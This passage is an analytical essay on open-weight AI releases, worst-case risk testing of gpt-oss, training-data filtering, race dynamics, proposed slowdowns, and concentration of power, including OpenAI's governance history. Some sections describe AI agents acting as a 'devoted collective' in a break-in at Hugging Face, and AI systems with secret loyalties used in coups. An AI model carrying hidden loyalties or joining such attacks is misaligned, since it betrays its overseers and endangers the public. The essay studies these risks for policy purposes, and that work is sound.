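A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. Tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests are therefore a poor guide to what people will eventually do with it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate the worst that a capable, well-funded attacker could do with it. They trained private versions of the larger gpt-oss model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

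They compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create a known threat. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own biology tests. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. It scored below o3 on every hacking test, and neither model completed any attacks in simulated computer networks without hints.

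OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed this work and agreed that the model had not reached the High level. It also reports that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model. But the researchers had given the extra training only to their own model, which would tend to make gpt-oss look more dangerous than its rivals. They also published enough for others to criticise.

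The findings about hacking soon went out of date. In August 2025 no model that Wallace and colleagues tested could get through even a simple simulated network unaided. Within a year Kimi K3 had completed "The Last Ones", the British institute's simulated attack. A worst-case test can support a decision to release the model tested, but it provides little evidence about the next model.

### Leaving dangerous subjects out of the training

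If users can remove safeguards that a developer adds at the end of training, the developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with small language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge useful for biological weapons. In one version they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

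The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects and performed just as well on everything else the researchers measured. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, but filtering still worked after as many as 10,000 steps of training on text about the dangerous subjects.

OpenAI had tried a milder approach with gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's knowledge. The two results are broadly compatible, since a model trained on half of the text about a subject may still learn most of it.

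Filtering can keep a model from learning a dangerous fact, but O'Brien and colleagues demonstrated that the model can still use the fact if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. Filtering is also better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can leave out a fairly narrow body of knowledge about pathogens without annoying many customers, but the skills a model needs to attack a program are largely the same ones it needs to write and repair one.

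### Harm compared with what?

OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss largely in terms of marginal risk, as it had with GPT-2. Releasing a model adds little risk if people can already do the same harm with other available tools. This argument is sound as far as it goes, and it keeps people from blaming a model for information its users could have found on Google. But the marginal risk depends on what the model is compared with, and that differs by field.

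Biology has a physical bottleneck, so giving novices more information may change little, as Hong and colleagues found. The risk is higher where a model supplies a skill that trained people lack. Specialised tools may matter more than chatbots for this reason. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the review, reports that 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. A new open-weight chatbot adds less risk if such tools are already freely available.

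Hacking needs no laboratory, so a capable model can carry out an attack as well as plan it. But skilled attackers could already do much of this, and defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. An open-weight model therefore adds the most risk when it gives unskilled people an ability that only experts had, before most users have installed the fixes. Cheap closed services can often produce the fake voices and messages used in fraud and impersonation, so one more open model may add little risk there, but defenders also gain little from it.

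Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each of ten releases makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, together they make success about 2.6 times as likely, even though each developer can truthfully say that it contributed little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this, and say that developers should consider the total risk as well as the risk each release adds. Shevlane and Dafoe had gone further, and thought researchers should disregard the excuse that someone else will publish soon and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good rule if the field can agree on it, but a laboratory that follows it alone may give up the benefits of a release without preventing the harm.

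### Preparing for attacks that succeed

If attackers will get these abilities from one source or another, defenders can concentrate on making attacks less damaging. In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that this kind of societal resilience is the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is usually slower. They want governments to use the extra time to reform their institutions.

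Their proposal has a large practical advantage over secrecy, because defenders don't need to know where an attack will come from. A hospital with good backups can recover whether the attacker used an open-weight model, tricked a closed one or used no AI. IISD reports that the 2026 review also described resilience as critical, and called for stronger infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats. Wallace and colleagues, who had just helped OpenAI decide to release a model, expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level, and want more spending on protection against biological and computer attacks.

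Organisations change slowly, which hurts resilience as well as helping it. A criminal gang can adopt a new model in an afternoon, while a health service may need years to replace its old computers. Nielsen also points out that markets provide too little protection, because a company that makes everyone safer cannot charge everyone for it. Altman's well-meaning majority might own millions of capable AIs and still leave the dull work of defence to others.

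Bostrom proposes that researchers and funders speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. His examples of protective technology include better monitoring of disease outbreaks, which would help against both natural and engineered epidemics. This strategy could let defenders contain some attacks that nobody can stop now. But it will take years, and open-weight models are only months behind closed ones.

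## Does openness leave time to make AI safe?

Society needs time to strengthen its defences against AI, and developers need time to check that their AI is safe. Bostrom's main worry about openness was that it would leave developers too little time for these checks.

Bostrom expected openness to speed up AI research slightly. He thought safety researchers would share their work anyway, so more openness would mainly help the rest of the field and leave safety further behind. He considered this effect modest, and faster progress also has benefits, since almost 1% of the world's people die every year and advanced AI might save many of them. He was much more concerned about how openness would change the last stage of the race to develop advanced AI.

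### Six months of work on a finished system

If every laboratory has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them. More laboratories will then be close to the front, and the leader will have a shorter lead.

Bostrom considers a developer that has a working advanced AI but needs another six months to design, install and test a way of controlling it. The developer can't do this work earlier because it depends on the details of the finished system. With a lead of a year, it can do the work and still be first, but with a lead of two months, it will finish four months after a rival that skips the work. If there are enough rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards. Bostrom's scenario is Alexander's race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, with an added reason why Dr. Good can't start his safety work sooner.

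A short lead also makes it harder for a developer to adopt any safety measure that weakens its AI. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer in a close race could not accept the slower speed, but one far ahead of everyone else could accept it for a while and look for a better method, or persuade other countries to keep the unsafe version out of use.

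### The race as a game

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) turned this argument into a mathematical model. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

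A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team, because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. Overtaking is worth just under *s* − *d*, so it is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it sets its safety at *d*/*e*, or at 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1.

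With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster even though the more capable team wins and both teams would have liked to avoid one. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 1 and there is no risk.

Openness can reduce both the lead and enmity. Publishing code shortens the lead, but Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. If publication cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 and enmity from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. Bostrom's objection therefore holds only if openness shortens the lead proportionally more than it reduces enmity. That is probably true of source code, which rivals can use at once. It is less likely for a promise to share the profits, which gives rivals a reason to relax without helping them catch up.

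The model also gives the overall risk when each team's capability is random. The figures below apply its formulas to teams with an enmity of 1. The largest possible gap in capability between teams is twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
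| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field. Halving the enmity between teams reduces the risk considerably. When teams know every team's capability, the risk falls from 42% to 23% with two teams and from 67% to 45% with five.

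More surprisingly, information can encourage teams to cut precautions. A team that knows it is just behind can see that cutting a few would put it in front, while a team that doesn't know its position has less reason to think so. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's laboratories publish test scores with each new model and outsiders rank the models, so the laboratories are probably much closer to the bottom row of the table.

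In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected to the model because teams need some safety for their AI to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator. The objection is a good one for faults that customers would notice, such as an assistant that ignores instructions, but weaker for faults that stay hidden until a system becomes powerful. The model also assumes that the race ends with the first AI. If AI arrives as a long series of products instead, a laboratory that loses one round can compete in the next, and everyone can learn from the winner's mistakes.

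### What outsiders can contribute

Openness may also make safety work faster, because many people can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter, organised by Microsoft, that supported open-weight models partly for this reason. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes its warning that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Some signatories, such as Nvidia and Amazon, also profit when open-weight models run on their chips or computers.

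Bostrom had seen a difficulty with this argument. Openness lets outsiders make a system more powerful as well as safer, so it gains time only if it helps safety work more than other work on the system. He thought it might, partly because developers deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its ability. He also suggested that outsiders would care more about safety, since everyone benefits from it, while the developer's staff have private reasons to improve the product. The second reason would not apply to a laboratory with unusually altruistic staff, but Bostrom warned that most laboratories will think they have such staff whether or not they do.

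Some safety experiments require a model's parameters. O'Brien and colleagues needed them to test whether filtering would last, as did OpenAI's researchers for their worst-case tests of gpt-oss. Both groups were studying models that they or their employer had trained, so they would have had the parameters without a public release. But releasing gpt-oss let others run similar tests without OpenAI's permission, which matters if the company has made a mistake or has something to hide.

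A laboratory can also give selected outsiders access without releasing its models to everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting a team of independent evaluators with access like that of employees. They are to examine both the finished models and how the company trains them, so they should learn more than someone who only downloads the parameters. However, a company that hosts evaluators has some say over who they are and what they may publish, so their findings only partly answer Hibbard's question about whether Dr. Good really is good.

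### Whether AIs would check one another

Altman hoped that many AIs would restrain one another, which would make a developer's failure to finish its safety work matter less. Bostrom doubted that they would. Competing AIs might hold one another back without protecting people, just as competition among modern humans did little to protect other human species. A balance between AIs could also collapse if one made a breakthrough. He compared people in such a world to the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to stay safe by siding with whichever strong state would win.

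Bostrom's worry about shared flaws applies more strongly to released parameters, because everyone who downloads a model starts with an identical copy. He also noted that even sound programs can interact badly, as in the Flash Crash of May 2010, when fairly simple trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. He thought that if a variety of AIs did improve safety, a single developer might be better at arranging it, because it could make the AIs equally strong. But a single developer's AIs would probably also resemble one another, so he could not say whether openness would produce more variety or less.

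The break-in at Hugging Face gives both sides some support. By Amodei's account, OpenAI's agents behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They helped one another attack rather than restraining one another. But they all came from one laboratory, and Hugging Face defended itself with help from another developer's open model. This is closer to what Altman had in mind, although people had to choose the model and use it.

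### A close race between closed laboratories

OpenAI and its main American rivals now keep their best models closed, which should lengthen leads if openness shortens them. Yet Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Few of them could spend six months on extra safety work without losing their place.

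These short leads suggest that secrecy alone will not give a leader the time Bostrom wanted it to have. They do not prove him wrong about openness, because the leads might be even shorter if these companies published everything. Open-weight developers are also close behind. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, by the measure in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* But if a leader stopped work, a closed rival would usually catch up first.

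Companies in this position have nevertheless paused. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to stop training its own models for a time, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a later interview, Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, he said he suspected OpenAI would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the parameters from theft and to improve work on aligning the model with its intended aims. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is about a quarter of the time in Bostrom's example.

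A careful laboratory may also lose less by falling behind than Bostrom feared. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He adds in a note that this works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, emphasized this point because it undermines the argument that Anthropic must race to make others safer. But if the first superhuman system really does settle everything, the laboratory that comes second will gain little from having set a good example.

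### From a cow to the Riemann hypothesis

How much a short lead matters depends on how fast AI improves near the end. In the hard takeoff Alexander describes on Slate Star Codex, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. This 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed was one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. AI helped prove it in November 2026, nearly eleven years after Alexander wrote.

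Progress in between came in steps that people could follow, from GPT-2 to ChatGPT to reasoning models, and rivals matched many of them within months. A month was therefore far too short an estimate for this stage, and Hibbard was right to expect slower progress, which favours the founders' plan.

The remaining progress to superhuman AI could still be faster. Alexander defined a hard takeoff by how much ability each research advance adds, not by how long it takes. Even if AI takes a long time to reach the level of a good mathematician, it might not take long to surpass it, especially if it can then do the research itself.

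Amodei thinks this has begun. In an earlier essay that Lockwood quotes, he described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the laboratory's own progress. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still steered or contributed to about 88% of changes to its code, according to Decrypt. But in an interview on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI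 betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had launched four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) noted that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own.

Both statements could be true. AI may be doing much more of the work while the remaining problems get harder, so progress continues at its usual rate. The pace may also have picked up since the report, although frequent launches don't prove it. Google's published measurements show no takeoff, and they are better evidence than an interview. But they cover only one laboratory, and Amodei was describing the whole industry.

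If AI does begin to speed up research, it will matter a great deal who has that AI. Suppose the leading laboratory's research becomes five times faster and nobody else's does. In three months it will make progress that would take a rival fifteen. The leader could then take Bostrom's six-month pause and still be ahead. If it released the AI's parameters, any rival with enough computers could speed up too, and the leader would lose much of its lead.

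### Slowing down together

Even if no laboratory can sustain a long pause alone, several might manage one together. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Bostrom makes the same argument. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. The signatories included Sutskever, who has since left OpenAI.

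Amodei also signed, and in September he set out a plan. Companies would admit independent evaluators. Democratic governments and their AI companies would agree on limits, and those governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom had similarly assumed that some safety work has to wait until the system exists.

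In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include risk assessments, outside testing, resident evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under that limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is starting with an experimental wait of 14 days. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

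Open-weight developers make such a plan harder to sustain. Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind, which is about as long as a 90-day wait. This comparison overstates the problem, because companies could keep working with older models during the wait and have unreleased models stronger than their public ones. But a slowdown of a year or two would give open-weight developers ample time to catch up unless they slowed down too. Many of the strongest are Chinese, so an American law would not bind them.

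Open-weight developers learn a good deal from the leaders, however, so they might not keep up their present speed if the leaders slowed down. They also have fewer chips. Amodei wants to preserve that gap, and his September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Chinese government responded with hostility. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the restrictions lengthen the American lead but also increase enmity, so they could leave the leader no safer. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions anyway.

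On the day Amodei's first essay appeared, the software engineer Gold (2026) proposed the opposite remedy in *An open letter to Dario*. He called for a law requiring companies to release the parameters of every model they offer to the public, which he said would "actually slow things down". A company that had to give away whatever it sold would earn less by being first. Bostrom had considered similar rules. He thought they might discourage investment in research but would also save laboratories from duplicating one another's work, and he could not say which effect would be larger. Gold's law would exempt models that a company keeps for internal use, so a company could hold back its best model and use it to build the next one, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow.

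By September 2026 the American government had debated a ban on open-weight models and decided against one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Any slowdown will therefore have to work even though anyone can download a fairly recent model. Most people who do so cannot train a stronger one, because that still takes a great deal of computing power. Hibbard expected that need to make large projects hard to hide. If he was right, governments could check whether the few developers able to build the next generation were keeping to an agreement, provided the Chinese developers had joined it.

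## Who should hold a capability that makes one person far more powerful?

Agreeing to slow AI down or keeping the strongest systems secret would probably leave those systems with a few developers. OpenAI's founders feared that concentration more than they feared giving the technology to everyone. If advanced AI makes its holder much more powerful than everyone else, people need either a holder they can trust or a way to avoid having only one.

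The main candidates are a company, a national government, an international body and everyone.

| Holder | Who could abuse the power | Who could stop them | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Its chief executive, its owners or a few insiders | Its board, staff and customers, and governments | A non-profit board at OpenAI, which dismissed Altman but could not make it last |
| A national government | A head of state, generals or spy agencies | Courts, legislatures, voters, and officials who refuse orders | Military contracts with AI companies, and voluntary reviews of new models |
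| An international body | A dominant member state, or the body's own officials | The other member states | The 1946 American plan for atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected |
| Everyone | Anyone with enough computing power | The other holders, if they can defend themselves | Open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by months |

### Alexander's case for tolerating a monopoly

Alexander thought a monopoly on AI would be bad but survivable. On Slate Star Codex, he considered the ways one might arise and thought none was nearly as bad as human extinction. People had once feared that Microsoft would use Windows to take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it, and anyone who dislikes Windows can use Linux for free. Rich people might get better AI than everyone else, as they do with most products. If a company became too strong, the government would break it up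 or regulate it. Alexander expected officials to act once somebody was perhaps a quarter as powerful as they were, so only a very fast takeoff could happen before they responded.

Even the idea of Google secretly building an AI stronger than the American government did not alarm him much. He wrote that he would prefer "constitutional limited government", but asked whether Google's co-founder Larry Page would really be such a bad ruler in a world of plenty, with a superintelligence advising him.

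Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, made a similar comparison in a January 2018 email to Musk that OpenAI later published. He wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and wanted the laboratory to show a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan that living under communism was better than nuclear war.

The comparison is convincing if the monopoly is temporary. But a ruler whose AI made rebellion impossible might stay in power indefinitely, which would be much closer to extinction in severity than a few decades of rule by Larry Page. Alexander also relied on the government to act in time. In *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" for advanced AI after he testified in 2023, and it still had not. The Trump administration does review some models before release, and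 may get access to them for up to 30 days, but participation is voluntary and the White House does not plan to publish its review framework.

### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

A government can restrain a company only if somebody can also restrain the government. In a democracy, courts and voters do much of this. When they fail, soldiers and officials can still refuse to carry out a dictator's orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this last obstacle by doing the soldiers' and officials' work.

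*AI-enabled coups* considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Such systems could replace people who might refuse to help with a coup, and they could also have secret loyalties. For example, an insider might train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its official owner, and an army might then adopt it. A few senior people could also get exclusive use of the strongest systems and build up their power until they were ready to act. The paper's summary names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

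A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would be taking a large risk. They would have to rely on their AIs to seize power for them, with few people left to keep the AIs under control, so the AIs could end up in charge instead. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups are not usually cautious.

This weakens Alexander's argument, because the government he relied on to restrain companies could itself become the danger, but it doesn't follow that everyone should have the AI. Davidson and colleagues want companies to share their strongest systems with several parties, check models for secret loyalties and enforce rules against misuse. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A legislature or court with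 access to the same AI as the president would be harder to deceive, and it could have that access without the AI also being given to people who would misuse it.

Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on reasoning about systems that may never exist. But it is hard to dispute its starting point, that rulers now depend on people who can refuse to obey.

### Free ideas and expensive computers

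Giving AI to everyone may protect against a dictator less than it seems to. Bostrom argued that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits, but that it doesn't necessarily spread power to ordinary people, because building AI takes computers as well as ideas.

If everyone has the same ideas, the developers with the most computing power will pull ahead. Computing power costs money, and governments can control it to some extent, so influence after advanced AI arrives would roughly follow wealth and power before it. Bostrom thought a small group was more likely to make a decisive discovery in secret than to acquire most of the world's computers. Openness would therefore protect the world from an upstart laboratory by favouring those who are already rich and powerful. Some people may prefer that, because existing governments, elites and ordinary citizens would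 at least all have some share, whereas an upstart would win just because it happened to be good at AI.

Openness has the opposite effect if computers are plentiful and only one idea is missing. When laboratories keep everything secret, each must make every discovery itself, which greatly favours large teams. Once they have published everything except the last idea, a small group has a realistic chance of finding it first.

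Bostrom illustrates this with a model he calls too simple to be realistic. If a researcher working alone has a 9.5% chance of finding any particular idea in the time available, a team of ten working at ten times the rate has a 63% chance.

| Ideas still missing | One researcher succeeds | A team of ten succeeds | The team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.09% | 25% | About 290 times |
| One | 9.5% | 63% | Under 7 times |

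If one idea were missing, ten researchers working separately would also have a 63% chance of at least one of them finding it. Belonging to a large organisation would no longer help, and anyone might find the idea.

Recent evidence suggests that ideas matter a lot. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including some that were among the most capable at the time. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated, in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), that better software across the industry reduces the computing needed to train a model of the same ability about sixfold each year. At that rate,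 a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with about 3 × 10^24 operations.

A company with a thousand times as many computers as a rival can use the better algorithm too, so these findings do not mean that somebody with a laptop can win. The company also needs those computers to discover which ideas work. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large clusters of computers mattered less than powerful ideas from top people. But in June 2017 he wrote, in emails that OpenAI published, that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

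A few owners hold much of that computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Musk's SpaceX owns Colossus 2, although he co-founded OpenAI partly to prevent a concentration of power.

The present situation therefore resembles Bostrom's first case more than his second. New ideas have arrived steadily and reached rivals within months, so the owners of computers have had time to use them. A last insight that made AI vastly better on ordinary hardware would change this, and nobody can rule one out.

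### A singleton need not be a dictatorship

A person who wants to stop a small group from capturing the future might still want a singleton, which Bostrom defines as a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. It could be a global dictatorship, a democratic world federation, or an alliance of all countries that could enforce its own rules. Openness makes both a singleton and capture by a small group less likely. Bostrom finds lowering the chance of capture attractive, but says that lowering the chance of a singleton "might be catastrophic".

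A divided world could not keep weapons like his engineered microorganism out of everybody's hands. He also worried about digital workers. If an owner can copy a working mind as easily as a file, he will keep making copies until the last one earns only enough to pay for its electricity and hardware. There might be enormous numbers of these minds, all working as hard as possible for only their upkeep, and they might be able to suffer. Only worldwide coordination could solve the problem, because software can move abroad almost instantly, and a country that passed a law to protect the minds would lose business to countries that hadn't.

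Bostrom's argument has a weakness that Altman identified in 2015, when he said nothing would counteract a single AI that went wrong. Similarly, a bad single world government would have no rivals abroad, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. A singleton would therefore need strong internal checks, and a joint project of many countries would have a better chance of building them than Google would.

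Bostrom judged that the political effects of a closer race would be bad on balance for humanity's long-term survival. In a note, he allowed that people who care mainly about those alive today could reasonably disagree, because a civilisation with superintelligence would be so rich that even a small share of its wealth would be enough for anyone. Getting some share would matter far more than getting a large one, and a close race would make it more likely that the benefits are widely spread.

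### How OpenAI tried to restrain its own leaders

OpenAI's founders faced the same question about their own laboratory. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the by-laws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. In 2016 he told The New Yorker, as quoted in The New Atlantis (2023), that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He had been reading James Madison's notes on the Constitutional Convention. He said that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him.

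Nobody has held an election to decide this. In 2017 OpenAI's founders were deciding which of them should run a new for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of the shares. In an email OpenAI published, he said he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On a board of sixteen he would appoint four members, and he said a quarter of the votes was the least he would be comfortable with.

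On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told him they could not accept. They shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that the new company's structure should not let Musk become a dictator either. They were not sure he would give up control later, even if he intended to. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked why he cared so much about the title of chief executive and how AGI connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of making money within a few years had kept them from raising the issue of control sooner. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and he left the board in February 2018.

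OpenAI selected and published the emails while it was fighting Musk in court, and the selection favors its case. But the letter reflects badly on all four founders. They had started a laboratory to prevent any one person from controlling AI, and within two years two of them feared that a third would.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16* (2026), quotes a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which reports that when Altman became chief executive, he privately agreed, as a safeguard, to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed the pact, although Brockman called it informal. The board was alarmed when it found out, because Altman had in effect appointed a second board.

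The same investigation describes a plan to make national governments compete to fund OpenAI. Clark, the policy director, recalled that Brockman wanted each country to find it dangerous not to pay. Brockman says he was not serious. OpenAI dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting.

Employees had even more influence in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a board member, had collected seventy pages of messages that he thought showed Altman should not run the company. The board had the legal right to remove him, and investors had no vote. But Fortune (2023) reported that more than 700 of the roughly 750 employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back and the board resigned. Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman, and its chief executive demanded changes to OpenAI's governance, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes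 Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. Sutskever changed his mind, and Altman returned within days.

The board had given no clear public reason for dismissing Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, says the board failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. An opinion article in The Information argued that the board was wrong. It said the directors had misapplied the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.

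Whether or not Altman deserved to lose his job, the episode shows that a board's legal power is of little use if the staff will not work for the leader it chooses. The staff prevailed because OpenAI could not operate without them. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of dependence. If AI did most of a laboratory's research, employees would find it harder to save a popular chief executive or stop a dangerous one.

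OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit company in October 2025. The non-profit that is supposed to oversee the company now owns 26% of it, and all but one of the non-profit's board members also sit on the company's board, according to the New Yorker article that Mowshowitz quotes.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk asked a court to enforce the founders' promises. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of secretly turning to moneymaking. OpenAI's other founders replied that he had known of the plans all along. OpenAI says in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk agreed to a for-profit structure in 2017, and that talks ended when OpenAI refused him full control.

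The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for filing the suit, according to Goldman's (2026) *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

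The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. If the case had gone further, jurors would have considered whether the founders misused Musk's donations and enriched themselves, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026) explains. OpenAI's victory therefore does not show how well a court could hold an AI company to its founding purpose.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

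Governments have begun to demand a say. Brockman expected this in July 2017, when he sketched OpenAI's future for Musk as a non-profit, then a company, then a "government project", with question marks for the date. One OpenAI source told Biddle that people there had discussed, with concern, whether the United States might nationalise the company. A former employee feared that military work could end with AIs designing their own successors in a secret programme, which outsiders could see even less of than a company. Some foreign staff wondered what would happen to their own countries.

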